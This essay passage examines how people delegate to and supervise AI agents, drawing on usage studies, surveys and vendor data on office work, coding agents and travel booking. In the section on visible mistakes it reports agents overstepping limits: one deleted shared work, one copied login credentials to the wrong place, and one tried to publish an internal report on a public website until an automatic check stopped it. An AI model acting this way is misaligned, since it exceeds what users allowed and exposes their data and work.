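Records of agent use outside coding are harder to find. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools available to agents, warns that existing research concentrates on American platforms. In Anthropic's data from its customers' agents, software accounted for almost half of the actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Those data include some ordinary office work. Anthropic's model scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, and watching email for urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Making restaurant reservations was among the tasks where agents had little autonomy. These results are consistent with people giving agents more freedom where mistakes do little harm. But sending reminders is also easy to automate, and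 nobody asked users why they set it up that way.

Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent stopped only for these, a 30-step task would average 0.24 stops, or about one stop every four tasks. An office agent would probably need more stops, because it sends more messages than a coding agent. Even so, approving only irreversible actions would interrupt people far less than approving every step.

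The largest study of a general browser agent comes from the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed use of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. The study sorted requests from 100,000 agent users by topic and task. One request could contain several tasks, so the task shares for a topic can add up to more than 100%.

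| Topic | Requests that included searching | Requests that included acting |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 49.1% | 32.8% writing or editing; 30.6% deleting or unsubscribing; 9.6% sending |
| Calendar | 24.6% | 71.0% creating or editing events |
| Professional networking | 53.8% | 31.4% sending messages or connection requests |
| Job applications | 57.1% | 65.7% completing applications |
| Flights and other transport | 93.4% | 9.5% booking |

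People asked the agent to write emails over three times as often as they asked it to send them, perhaps because they wanted to read a draft first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, offers some support for this explanation. It reports that Comet proceeds on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. Users can't count on Comet to ask for approval, so those who want to check an email before it is sent have a good reason to ask only for a draft.

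But the email figures don't prove that people were reluctant to let the agent send email. Someone who asks an agent to unsubscribe from newsletters has nothing to send, and someone who receives a draft may send it themselves because that takes only a second. Requests on other topics are also evidence against a general reluctance to let agents act. People readily had Comet change their calendars, and nearly a third of professional-networking requests included sending something to another person.

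Users also asked agents to delete emails or unsubscribe about three times as often as they asked them to send emails. This may be because users have to answer for the messages they send, and a badly worded one can embarrass them in front of a customer, while a deleted newsletter affects only the user, who may not miss it. The difference could also be due to the number of unwanted newsletters in most inboxes.

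About 30% of the agent requests were for professional purposes, but the data did not directly cover companies' accounts, and Yang and colleagues caution that Comet's users were early adopters. The figures give a fair picture of what enthusiasts delegated in 2025, but they are a poor basis for estimating what an accounts department would delegate today.

A more recent Perplexity study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), includes data on pauses and interruptions. It compared the company's general agent, Computer, with its search assistant, using matched sessions in which the same person had given both products almost the same request. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session without the user, compared with 33 seconds for the search assistant.

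In a newsletter post about the study, Jeremy Yang reports that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions. It asked for approval in 24.2% and asked an open question in 16.9%. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, slightly more than the 3.4% for the search assistant. Yang takes this as a sign that people largely trusted the agent to finish.

Some of them may not have been watching. An agent that works for 26 minutes is meant to let its user do something else, and users rarely interrupt an agent they aren't watching, however badly it performs. Users could also have objected when the agent paused, or corrected the finished work. They asked more follow-up questions to check or extend the result than they did with the search assistant. Users may have shifted their supervision to the end of the task, where a count of interruptions would miss it.

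### Whether supervision uses up the time saved

Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer reduced the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36, a saving of 87%. But they assumed, rather than measured, that people spent ten minutes supervising the agent. People would still save time if supervision took much longer, because it would have to take about 24 times as long to cancel the benefit. The size of the saving is less certain, because the time people would have needed to do the work themselves was also an estimate.

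*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared how people and agents carry out 16 realistic tasks. People who used AI to help with parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent more time checking and fixing its output.

The two results may both be right. The agents of 2025 made more mistakes, and checking a weak agent can take longer than doing the work. But Perplexity sells the agent that saved so much time, and three of the study's four authors work there, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. A timed study of employees using current agents, including time spent reading and correcting the results, would be more convincing than either.

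### What happens when companies introduce agents

Johnston and colleagues examined how people used Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and other office work, up to June 2026. Among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex. The share was 17.3% for people with organisational accounts and almost 100% for OpenAI's own staff.

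These differences show that better technology alone doesn't determine adoption, because people in all three groups could use the same product. Johnston and colleagues suggest that access to relevant files, management expectations, skills and arrangements for reviewing the work also matter, but they can't say how much each contributes. OpenAI's employees know the models well, can use them without limits, and work for a company with an obvious interest in agents.

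In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work through Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of the text and other output they generated with Codex and ChatGPT, and within another month about 75%. During this period, the company ran training sessions and collected regular feedback, and the tool improved. Any of these could have caused the increase, and employees at an AI company may also have felt that their managers expected them to use Codex.

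The average legal user in other organisations generated only 1.9% of their output with Codex. But Codex produced 17.6% of the group's total output, because the few who used it used it heavily. A company that measured only total output could easily think adoption was much broader than it was.

The heaviest users also had to supervise differently. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while 67.4% of users in other organisations never ran more than one. Among the top 1% of users at OpenAI, each user's agents worked a combined total of about 71 hours a day. Someone working eight hours a day would have to watch about nine agents at a time to follow all that work. In practice, these users must rely on the agents to ask for help, or check the work when it is finished.

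Anthropic's customer stories describe similar arrangements. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers review code changes after agents finish them in auto mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted it because tiresome permission requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks entirely. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, but Gusto's reason fits the settings that many other users had chosen, and it suggests that too many checkpoints can leave a company with less supervision than a few would.

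None of these roll-outs shows that a particular form of supervision caused people to adopt an agent. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users in its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, and attributes this to fewer interruptions. But the most productive programmers may be the most likely to adopt a feature that saves them time. At Garner Health, high use of auto mode would be weak evidence of what employees wanted, because their employer had chosen it for them.

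Field experiments can address this problem by giving a tool to some employees but not to similar ones. Johnston and colleagues describe one by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. It saved them a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that it changed how much work they did or which tasks they worked on. The tool was an integrated assistant, not an agent that carries out whole tasks, but the result still suggests that a company can save its employees time without changing how they divide up their work.

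A similar experiment could test different ways of supervising an agent. A company could give every team the same agent but randomly assign some teams to approve every email, others to approve only emails to customers, and the rest to review a sample afterwards. After three months, it could compare how often people still used the agent, how many mistakes reached customers and how much time the checking took. Without such an experiment, companies can't tell whether the way employees supervise an agent makes them more or less likely to use it.

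### After a visible mistake

Coding agents have made mistakes that people outside software would recognise. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted shared work after misunderstanding an instruction, and another copied an engineer's login credentials to the wrong place. In a later case, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website, but an automatic check stopped it. Each agent was trying to complete its task but went beyond what the user had intended.

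Anthropic responded to such incidents by improving its automatic checks, and it made auto mode the default for its own staff. This shows that an employer can tighten the limits on an agent without going back to having people approve each step. Anthropic doesn't report how the incidents affected the trust of the employees involved in the agent.

In the Claude Code records, people with hundreds of sessions auto-approved more often than beginners did, even though they must have seen the agent fail many times. At first sight, this suggests that people keep trusting an agent after it makes mistakes. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often stopped using it.

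The records can't settle this disagreement, because anyone who gave up after a bad mistake never reached 750 sessions. Those who did may have had better luck or cared less about errors. A company would learn more by following everyone who experienced a serious mistake, including those who stopped using the agent, and comparing them with colleagues who did similar work without such a mistake.

A study would also need to look beyond whether people kept using the agent. After an agent emails the wrong customer, an account manager might still let it draft messages but not send them. Or she might keep using it as before because her manager requires it, so the usage records would show no change even if she no longer trusted it.

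## Travel booking: handing over the search and keeping the purchase

Surveys about travel seem to contradict each other. Of the nine areas of life that Wheeler and colleagues asked about, travel was the one people most wanted to automate, with an average of 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 21.1% of the travel ratings, people wanted the AI to do everything. The experts who rated tasks for Shao and colleagues also put most of travel agents' work at H1, the level where an agent works alone. But Booking.com's *The Global AI Sentiment Report* (2025) found that only 12% of people were comfortable with AI making decisions independently. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) describes an Accenture survey in which only 9% of consumers would let an agent buy things on its own.

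The surveys contradict each other mostly because they asked different questions. Many people would hand over much of the planning for a trip, but only about one in ten would let an agent pay for it without asking them first.

### What the questions covered

Wheeler and colleagues' travel average combines five tasks, and only one, "finding and booking flights, hotels, and transit", involves buying anything. The other four are tracking a lost bag, writing a packing list, planning a commute and finding a restaurant. About 58 people rated each task, and the researchers don't report booking separately. About 61 people in total wanted the AI to do their whole travel task, so it is possible that none of them had rated booking. Even a separate result for booking wouldn't show whether people want to make the purchase themselves, because the description combines finding a flight with paying for it.

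The experts' H1 rating described what agents could do in early 2025, not what anyone wanted them to do. Travel agents most often chose H2, which still leaves a little human input, and they were rating trips they arrange for customers. Ticket agents and travel clerks were much less keen on automation. Their average score for wanting it was 1.50 out of 5 for tracing lost baggage and 1.67 for confirming reservations or telling customers about changes. These are among the lowest scores in the database, though each could come from only a few people. Clerks may see helping a traveller with a missing suitcase as the best part of the job, even though the traveller may not care whether a person or a machine finds it.

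Booking.com's 12% comes from asking 37,325 people in 33 markets about AI making decisions in general, not about travel, and some of them may have been thinking of medical care or loans. Accenture's 9% covers all kinds of purchases. According to the trade news site CX Dive, the figure was 7% for travel and 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts.

Differences between the samples probably explain only a little of the gap. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 61.9% of people had a positive attitude to AI, compared with 49% in Booking.com's. Booking.com's respondents with positive views were much more comfortable with AI deciding alone. But a rough calculation suggests that with the same share of positive respondents as the Wheeler survey, Booking.com's 12% would have risen only to about 15%.

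Country makes a bigger difference. On the same Booking.com question, 36% of Indians were comfortable (Hospibuz, *India among the most AI-positive countries globally*, 2025), compared with 7% of Canadians (Travelpress, *Booking.com report offers insights on Canadian and global travellers’ use of AI*). This makes the high travel score harder to explain, because Wheeler and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and North Americans were the most uncomfortable with AI autonomy of the four world regions in Booking.com's survey.

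Surveys that ask the same people about several steps are more useful, because the sample stays the same. In Accenture's survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 71% wanted an agent that can plan and book a complete trip. But when asked about purchases in general, only 32% would let an agent choose for them and then ask them to approve the payment, and 9% would let it buy on its own. Evidently, many people who want an agent that can book a trip don't want it to book without asking. The survey also found that 74% trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. That figure alone would give a very misleading picture of how much authority people want to give up.

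An American survey found a similar drop. HUMAN Security's *Are Americans Using AI To Plan Their Summer Vacations?* (2026) reports that 43% of more than 2,400 people were comfortable with an AI booking travel if they gave final approval before payment. Only 12% were comfortable if it booked without asking each time.

HUMAN Security sells software for controlling AI agents on websites, so it benefits when people worry about autonomy. Accenture advises companies that want to sell through agents, so it benefits when consumers seem ready for them. Both figures, 12% and 7%, are more believable because they are low despite the sponsors' opposing interests. The reluctance extends beyond travel. In a survey of 322 American consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026), at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even in categories such as household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow down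 their options for household supplies.

An earlier Accenture survey of 584 American travel shoppers found a much higher figure, with 59.1% comfortable with an agent mostly or fully automating their holiday travel planning and purchasing. Hotel Investment Today (2025) describes this as almost 60% being ready for "fully AI-booked travel", but 26% of the respondents had chosen 51% to 75% automation, an option that kept some review or approval for them. The remaining 33% or so presumably wanted more automation than this, and they are still far more than 7%. The scale may explain the difference, because it combined planning and purchasing in one percentage. A traveller who wants AI to do 90% of the work may well mean everything except the payment.

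### From search to payment

HUMAN Security's survey covers the most steps of a trip.

| What the AI would do | Share of Americans who would trust it or be comfortable |
|---|---|
| Help find local activities | 64% |
| Help compare prices | 59% |
| Help find places to stay | 51% |
| Help create an itinerary | 48% |
| Help track price drops | 44% |
| Help find flights | 40% |
| Book, with the traveller's final approval before payment | 43% |
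| Handle payment information securely | 18% |
| Book without asking each time, within a set budget and preferences | 12% |

The first six figures come from a list of tasks that people would most trust AI to help with, and the last three from separate questions, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The figure for flights may be low because people are happy with the comparison sites they already use, rather than because they want to search for flights themselves.

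**Search and itinerary.** Support for AI planning depends on how much of the planning people keep for themselves. *Why Experienced Travelers Say 'No' to Autonomous AI Booking* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 48% of one sample would trust AI to help create an itinerary, but only 20% of another, travellers surveyed by the travel-protection company Global Rescue in autumn 2025, were comfortable with an agent designing a complete one. The questions differed as well as the samples, and only 18% of Global Rescue's respondents had heard of agentic AI before the survey, so many were judging something they had just read about.

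Travellers who leave the search to AI also depend on where it looks, because an agent can't shortlist a fare on a site it never checked. The consulting firm Bain gave three language models 60 flight requests that didn't name an airline. The models went directly to airlines' own websites only about 5% of the time, and they often sent users to an online travel agency even when an airline was their first choice. Bain recommends that airlines make their sites easier for agents to read, which is work Bain could help with. None of the survey questions in the table covered whether people would want to check where the options came from.

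CX Dive reports that fewer than a third of travellers would let AI make the final booking decision, even if they made the payment themselves. One person from Hong Kong told Accenture's interviewers that an agent could handle plane tickets, but not the choice of a hotel room or an airline seat, because "the little details matter", such as the view and the position. Even booking a flight can evidently involve several decisions, some of which people are happy to delegate.

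Final approval makes a large difference, but 44% of respondents in HUMAN Security's survey were uncomfortable with AI booking travel even if they approved the payment. Some of them may have been worried about their card, since 58% of respondents would not trust AI systems to handle payment information securely. Approving the payment doesn't address that worry, because the agent may already have the card number. It would be better to have the traveller enter the card details on the airline's page and let the agent fill in everything else.

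In a HUMAN Security survey on AI booking, 46% of respondents were concerned about costly mistakes, 36% about a lack of human oversight, 31% about payment security and 23% about loss of control. Twice as many worried about mistakes as about losing control, which suggests that much of the demand for approval, though not all, would fade if agents proved reliable. Those who chose "lack of human oversight" could have been worried about either mistakes or losing control.

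People also expect protection when a booking goes wrong. If an AI's mistake cost them money or disrupted a trip, 40% would hold the company that built the tool responsible, 20% would hold the user responsible, and 19% would say the responsibility is shared. Microsoft's terms for personal accounts, however, make the user responsible for what its agent does. Travellers who assume the company will pay may check bookings less carefully than they should.

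**Changes after booking.** About 38% of Global Rescue's respondents were comfortable with an agent applying promotional codes or adjusting bookings to find better deals, but only 22% were comfortable with it automatically rebooking disrupted flights or hotels. A discount on a trip they have already chosen leaves little to decide, while a replacement flight is a new choice and may arrive too late for the trip's purpose.

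### Holidays and business trips

Planning can be part of the fun of a holiday. CX Dive reports that 44% of travellers in Accenture's survey wanted to stay involved because they enjoy it. Chipkin's *More than a Third of Loyal Travelers Would Let AI Agent Switch* describes the finding more carefully. It says that 44% wanted to stay involved in at least one part of the journey because they enjoy browsing *or* feel an emotional connection to a travel brand, so the share who enjoy browsing could be well below 44%. In HUMAN Security's survey, 43% had a different worry, that planning with AI would make the trip itself more generic.

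Neither reason applies well to the account manager's trip to Lisbon. She didn't choose the destination, she may have made the trip many times, and she isn't paying. She has to follow a travel policy, get reimbursed and arrive before the meeting. Her employer also wants to know where she is if something goes wrong.

Business travellers do seem more willing to use agents, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell booking services. *From PA to AI* (Palamountain, 2025) reports a Booking.com for Business survey in which more than half of business travellers embraced autonomous agents to plan and book trips. That is far above the 12% in Booking.com's general survey, but "embraced" could mean anything from liking the idea to letting an agent pay. Navan, which sells a travel and expense platform, found that 76% of travellers trust AI for straightforward travel and expense tasks, up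 from 59%. Limiting the figure to straightforward tasks excludes most of the cases where someone would want to supervise.

Frequent travellers are probably more open to booking agents, whatever the purpose of the trip. In HUMAN Security's survey, 34% of people who travel very often would let AI book for them, including 13% without hesitation. They may know what a good booking looks like, or be tired of making bookings themselves. But only 31% of this group would trust an AI more than a human travel agent with an important trip.

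#### Whose rules the agent follows

Company travel policy complicates who stays in charge of a booking. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte (2026), 60% of travel managers prioritised booking compliance to control costs, making it the most common measure. But nearly half of American business travellers admit to bending or breaking travel or expense policy, according to SAP Concur (2026), which sells expense software. Navan found that 80% of travellers sometimes book outside their company's platform.

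An agent that follows the policy strictly would take away some of this freedom. An employee who insists on booking her own hotel may trust the agent's competence but want the hotel next to the customer's office, which costs $15 more than the limit, or the chain where she collects points. Loyalty schemes create a conflict because the employer pays for the room and the traveller usually keeps the points. In Accenture's survey, 36% of travellers who were loyal to a few brands would let an agent switch their hotel or airline for a better fit. Chipkin doesn't separate business trips from holidays, so the effect of someone else paying remains unclear.

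SAP Concur also found that 72% of American business travellers would use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, which suggests that most don't object to AI itself. Many may prefer an agent that serves their own interests to one that serves the company's. Employers could then have less oversight than before, because the finance department can't check an agent it doesn't know about.

Expense claims raise the opposite concern, that employees might exploit a lenient AI system. In an earlier survey, SAP Concur (2025) found that 44% of respondents thought an AI-enabled approval platform would be easier to deceive. They may be wrong, but some employees who believe this will probably try. A company would then have a reason to keep a person checking doubtful claims, even if travellers were glad to hand over the filing.

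#### What travel managers would allow

The people who run company travel programmes, known as travel buyers, are more comfortable with automation than travellers are. GBTA, a trade association for business travel, surveyed about 210 buyers on how they felt about AI making various decisions (GBTA, 2026).

| Decision the AI would make | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending flights and hotels from a traveller's preferences and history | 74% | 26% |
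| Recommending changes to travel policy | 70% | 29% |
| Recommending flights and hotels from meetings in the calendar | 64% | 35% |
| Carrying out a request to exchange or cancel a booking | 62% | 36% |
| Rebooking flights automatically during disruption | 57% | 40% |

Buyers become less comfortable as the AI moves from recommending to acting, but the drop is much smaller than in the consumer surveys. This is probably partly because buyers are deciding for other people. If an agent rebooks someone onto a flight with two changes, the traveller bears the inconvenience, not the buyer. Buyers are also responsible for the travel programme's costs. Hotel Management's *Technology and distribution gaps slow business travel progress* reports that nearly all of them were comfortable with AI recommending flights and hotels at the company's negotiated rates, compared with 74% for recommendations based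 on what the traveller likes.

In the fuller report from GBTA (2026), 89% of buyers were interested in automated disruption management and rebooking. Since only 57% were comfortable with AI rebooking flights automatically, many must want the feature but have doubts about letting it act alone.

Disruption is nonetheless the strongest practical case for letting an agent act first. The ask-or-proceed rule weighs the time and attention lost to an interruption, but when an airline cancels a flight, the last seat on the next one may also go while the agent waits for an answer. If the account manager is in the air or asleep, that might take hours. But she may be the only one who knows that the customer would happily move the meeting to the afternoon, or that there is no point in going if she misses it. Where the airline's rules allow it, the agent could reserve a refundable seat at once and ask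 her afterwards. She could then still make the meeting without being committed to the flight.

Travel managers may be more optimistic about AI than their experience with it justifies. Charpin and Livengood (2026), who work for Mastercard, report in *The next destination for business travel is autonomy* that travel decision-makers expect AI to manage most travel and expense decisions within five years. Mastercard sells payment services for such a system. In a survey reported by Davis, travel managers who already offered travellers a chatbot or virtual agent rated its effectiveness at 3.52 out of 5, lower than nearly every other AI tool. A poor chatbot could easily make employees reluctant to trust the same company's agent with a booking.

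### What booking agents do alone

Booking products have changed quickly. In November 2025, agents could not yet book independently, according to Oman Observer's *What is Agentic AI* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article. They could track prices, check hotel availability and compile the results for the traveller. An executive at the booking site Priceline said the technology for automatic purchases already existed, but that the company didn't yet know how much autonomy customers wanted.

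PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Takes the Wheel in Travel Planning and Booking* describes products that go further and handle bookings. TripGenie, from the booking site Trip.com, plans an itinerary and completes the bookings in the same conversation. Expedia's service agent changes and cancels existing bookings, and Amazon's Alexa Plus lets people make reservations by voice. For business travel, Amadeus, Microsoft and Accenture have built an agent that employees can talk to in Microsoft Teams. It checks company policy and availability and makes the booking.

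These descriptions leave out the most important detail for supervision, which is whether the traveller approves the payment. PYMNTS writes that TripGenie "completes bookings", which could mean that it charges a stored card or that it opens a payment page and waits for the traveller to pay. The 12% and the 43% in HUMAN Security's survey reflect the same distinction. General-purpose agents also differ in this way, so a traveller who switches from ChatGPT Agent to Comet could lose her final approval without noticing. A booking company should tell customers when its agent will stop before they enter a card number.

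Even when a traveler allows an agent to make a booking, it may be unable to finish. Bain tried to book with several major European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies, using three kinds of tool: the agencies' own plug-ins for AI assistants, agents that operate a browser, and model-generated links to airline sites. Bain counted an attempt as successful if it reached the payment page, even without a purchase, but none of the tools got there reliably. Attempts on the agencies' sites did better than those on the airlines' sites. Browser agents often got stuck on date pickers or fare menus, sometimes for 10 to 20 minutes, before giving up and sending the user to another site.

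Bain's brief is undated, and no comparable public test appears to exist for the booking agents on sale in late 2026. Current agents are much better at operating websites, so failures with date pickers are probably far less common now. Other obstacles in the test have less to do with ability. Airlines use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) and two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to the customer. A more capable agent may still have to ask the traveller for that code. In the plan-then-execute experiment, an old model booked simulated flights almost perfectly, but it didn't have to get past these defences.

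These security checks require the traveller to step in before the purchase goes through, though nobody designed them for supervising an agent. A traveller who types in a code from her phone confirms that she owns the card, but she may not have looked at the date of the flight. An airline that wants the check to catch mistakes as well as fraud could show the route, date and price in the same message as the code.

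### Permission given in advance

Supporters of booking agents have a good reply to the demand for final approval. According to the Oman Observer, they argue that authorising a purchase in advance, within set criteria, is hardly different from making it yourself. Suppose the account manager tells the agent to buy any direct flight to Lisbon on Monday after four o'clock, for under $250, with either of two airlines. If it buys one while she is in a meeting, she has still made the decisions about the day, the price limit and the acceptable airlines, but in advance.

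This is right for the situations her instructions cover. A limit can protect her better than a last-minute approval, because software can enforce a maximum price every time, while a tired person may approve the wrong fare. It also lets the agent make some purchases she might otherwise miss, such as a cheap ticket on sale for an hour in the middle of the night.

The limits don't cover preferences she left out. If five flights meet her conditions, the agent may buy the one at ten in the evening because it costs $6 less, although she would gladly have paid $40 more to arrive in time for dinner. In terms of the ask-or-proceed rule, her limits reduce the loss from the errors they rule out, but not the loss from missing a flight she would have preferred. She could add rules about arrival times and luggage, but at some point it would be quicker to look at three flights and pick one. Limits set in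 advance work best when she doesn't care which permitted option she gets or knows the route well enough to say exactly what she wants.

Survey respondents don't seem persuaded by the argument. In HUMAN Security's survey, 12% accepted an AI that would stay within the budget and preferences they had set, and in Accenture's, 9% accepted an agent acting "within defined boundaries". Both questions included the limits that supporters recommend, and about nine in ten people still did not accept the AI. A report by the travel publication Skift found that only 2% of travellers were ready to let AI book or modify plans autonomously after receiving human guidance.

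But these people were reacting to a phrase in a questionnaire. They didn't set any limits, see which flights would meet them, or learn whether they could cancel. People who did all that might accept far more, particularly for small purchases. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that experimenting with low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable moving towards autonomous agents. A fair test would let travellers set their own limits for a real trip, then show them the agent's chosen flight before it paid. The final approval would add little except reassurance if they nearly always kept that flight. If they often changed it, they had left something they cared about out of their limits.

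Permission also gets out of date. If the account manager sets her conditions on Wednesday and the customer moves the meeting on Friday, an agent that buys the ticket on Saturday would follow her instructions exactly and still waste the fare. An expiry date on the permission would help, and so would having the agent check her calendar again before it pays.

In business travel, the person who sets the limits is often not the person who travels. A company policy with a maximum fare and a list of permitted hotels in effect authorises bookings in advance, so an agent that books within it leaves the travel manager in charge. An account manager travelling under that policy keeps a say only if she can add her own limits, such as no departures before seven in the morning, and the agent has to ask someone when it can't meet both her limits and the company's.
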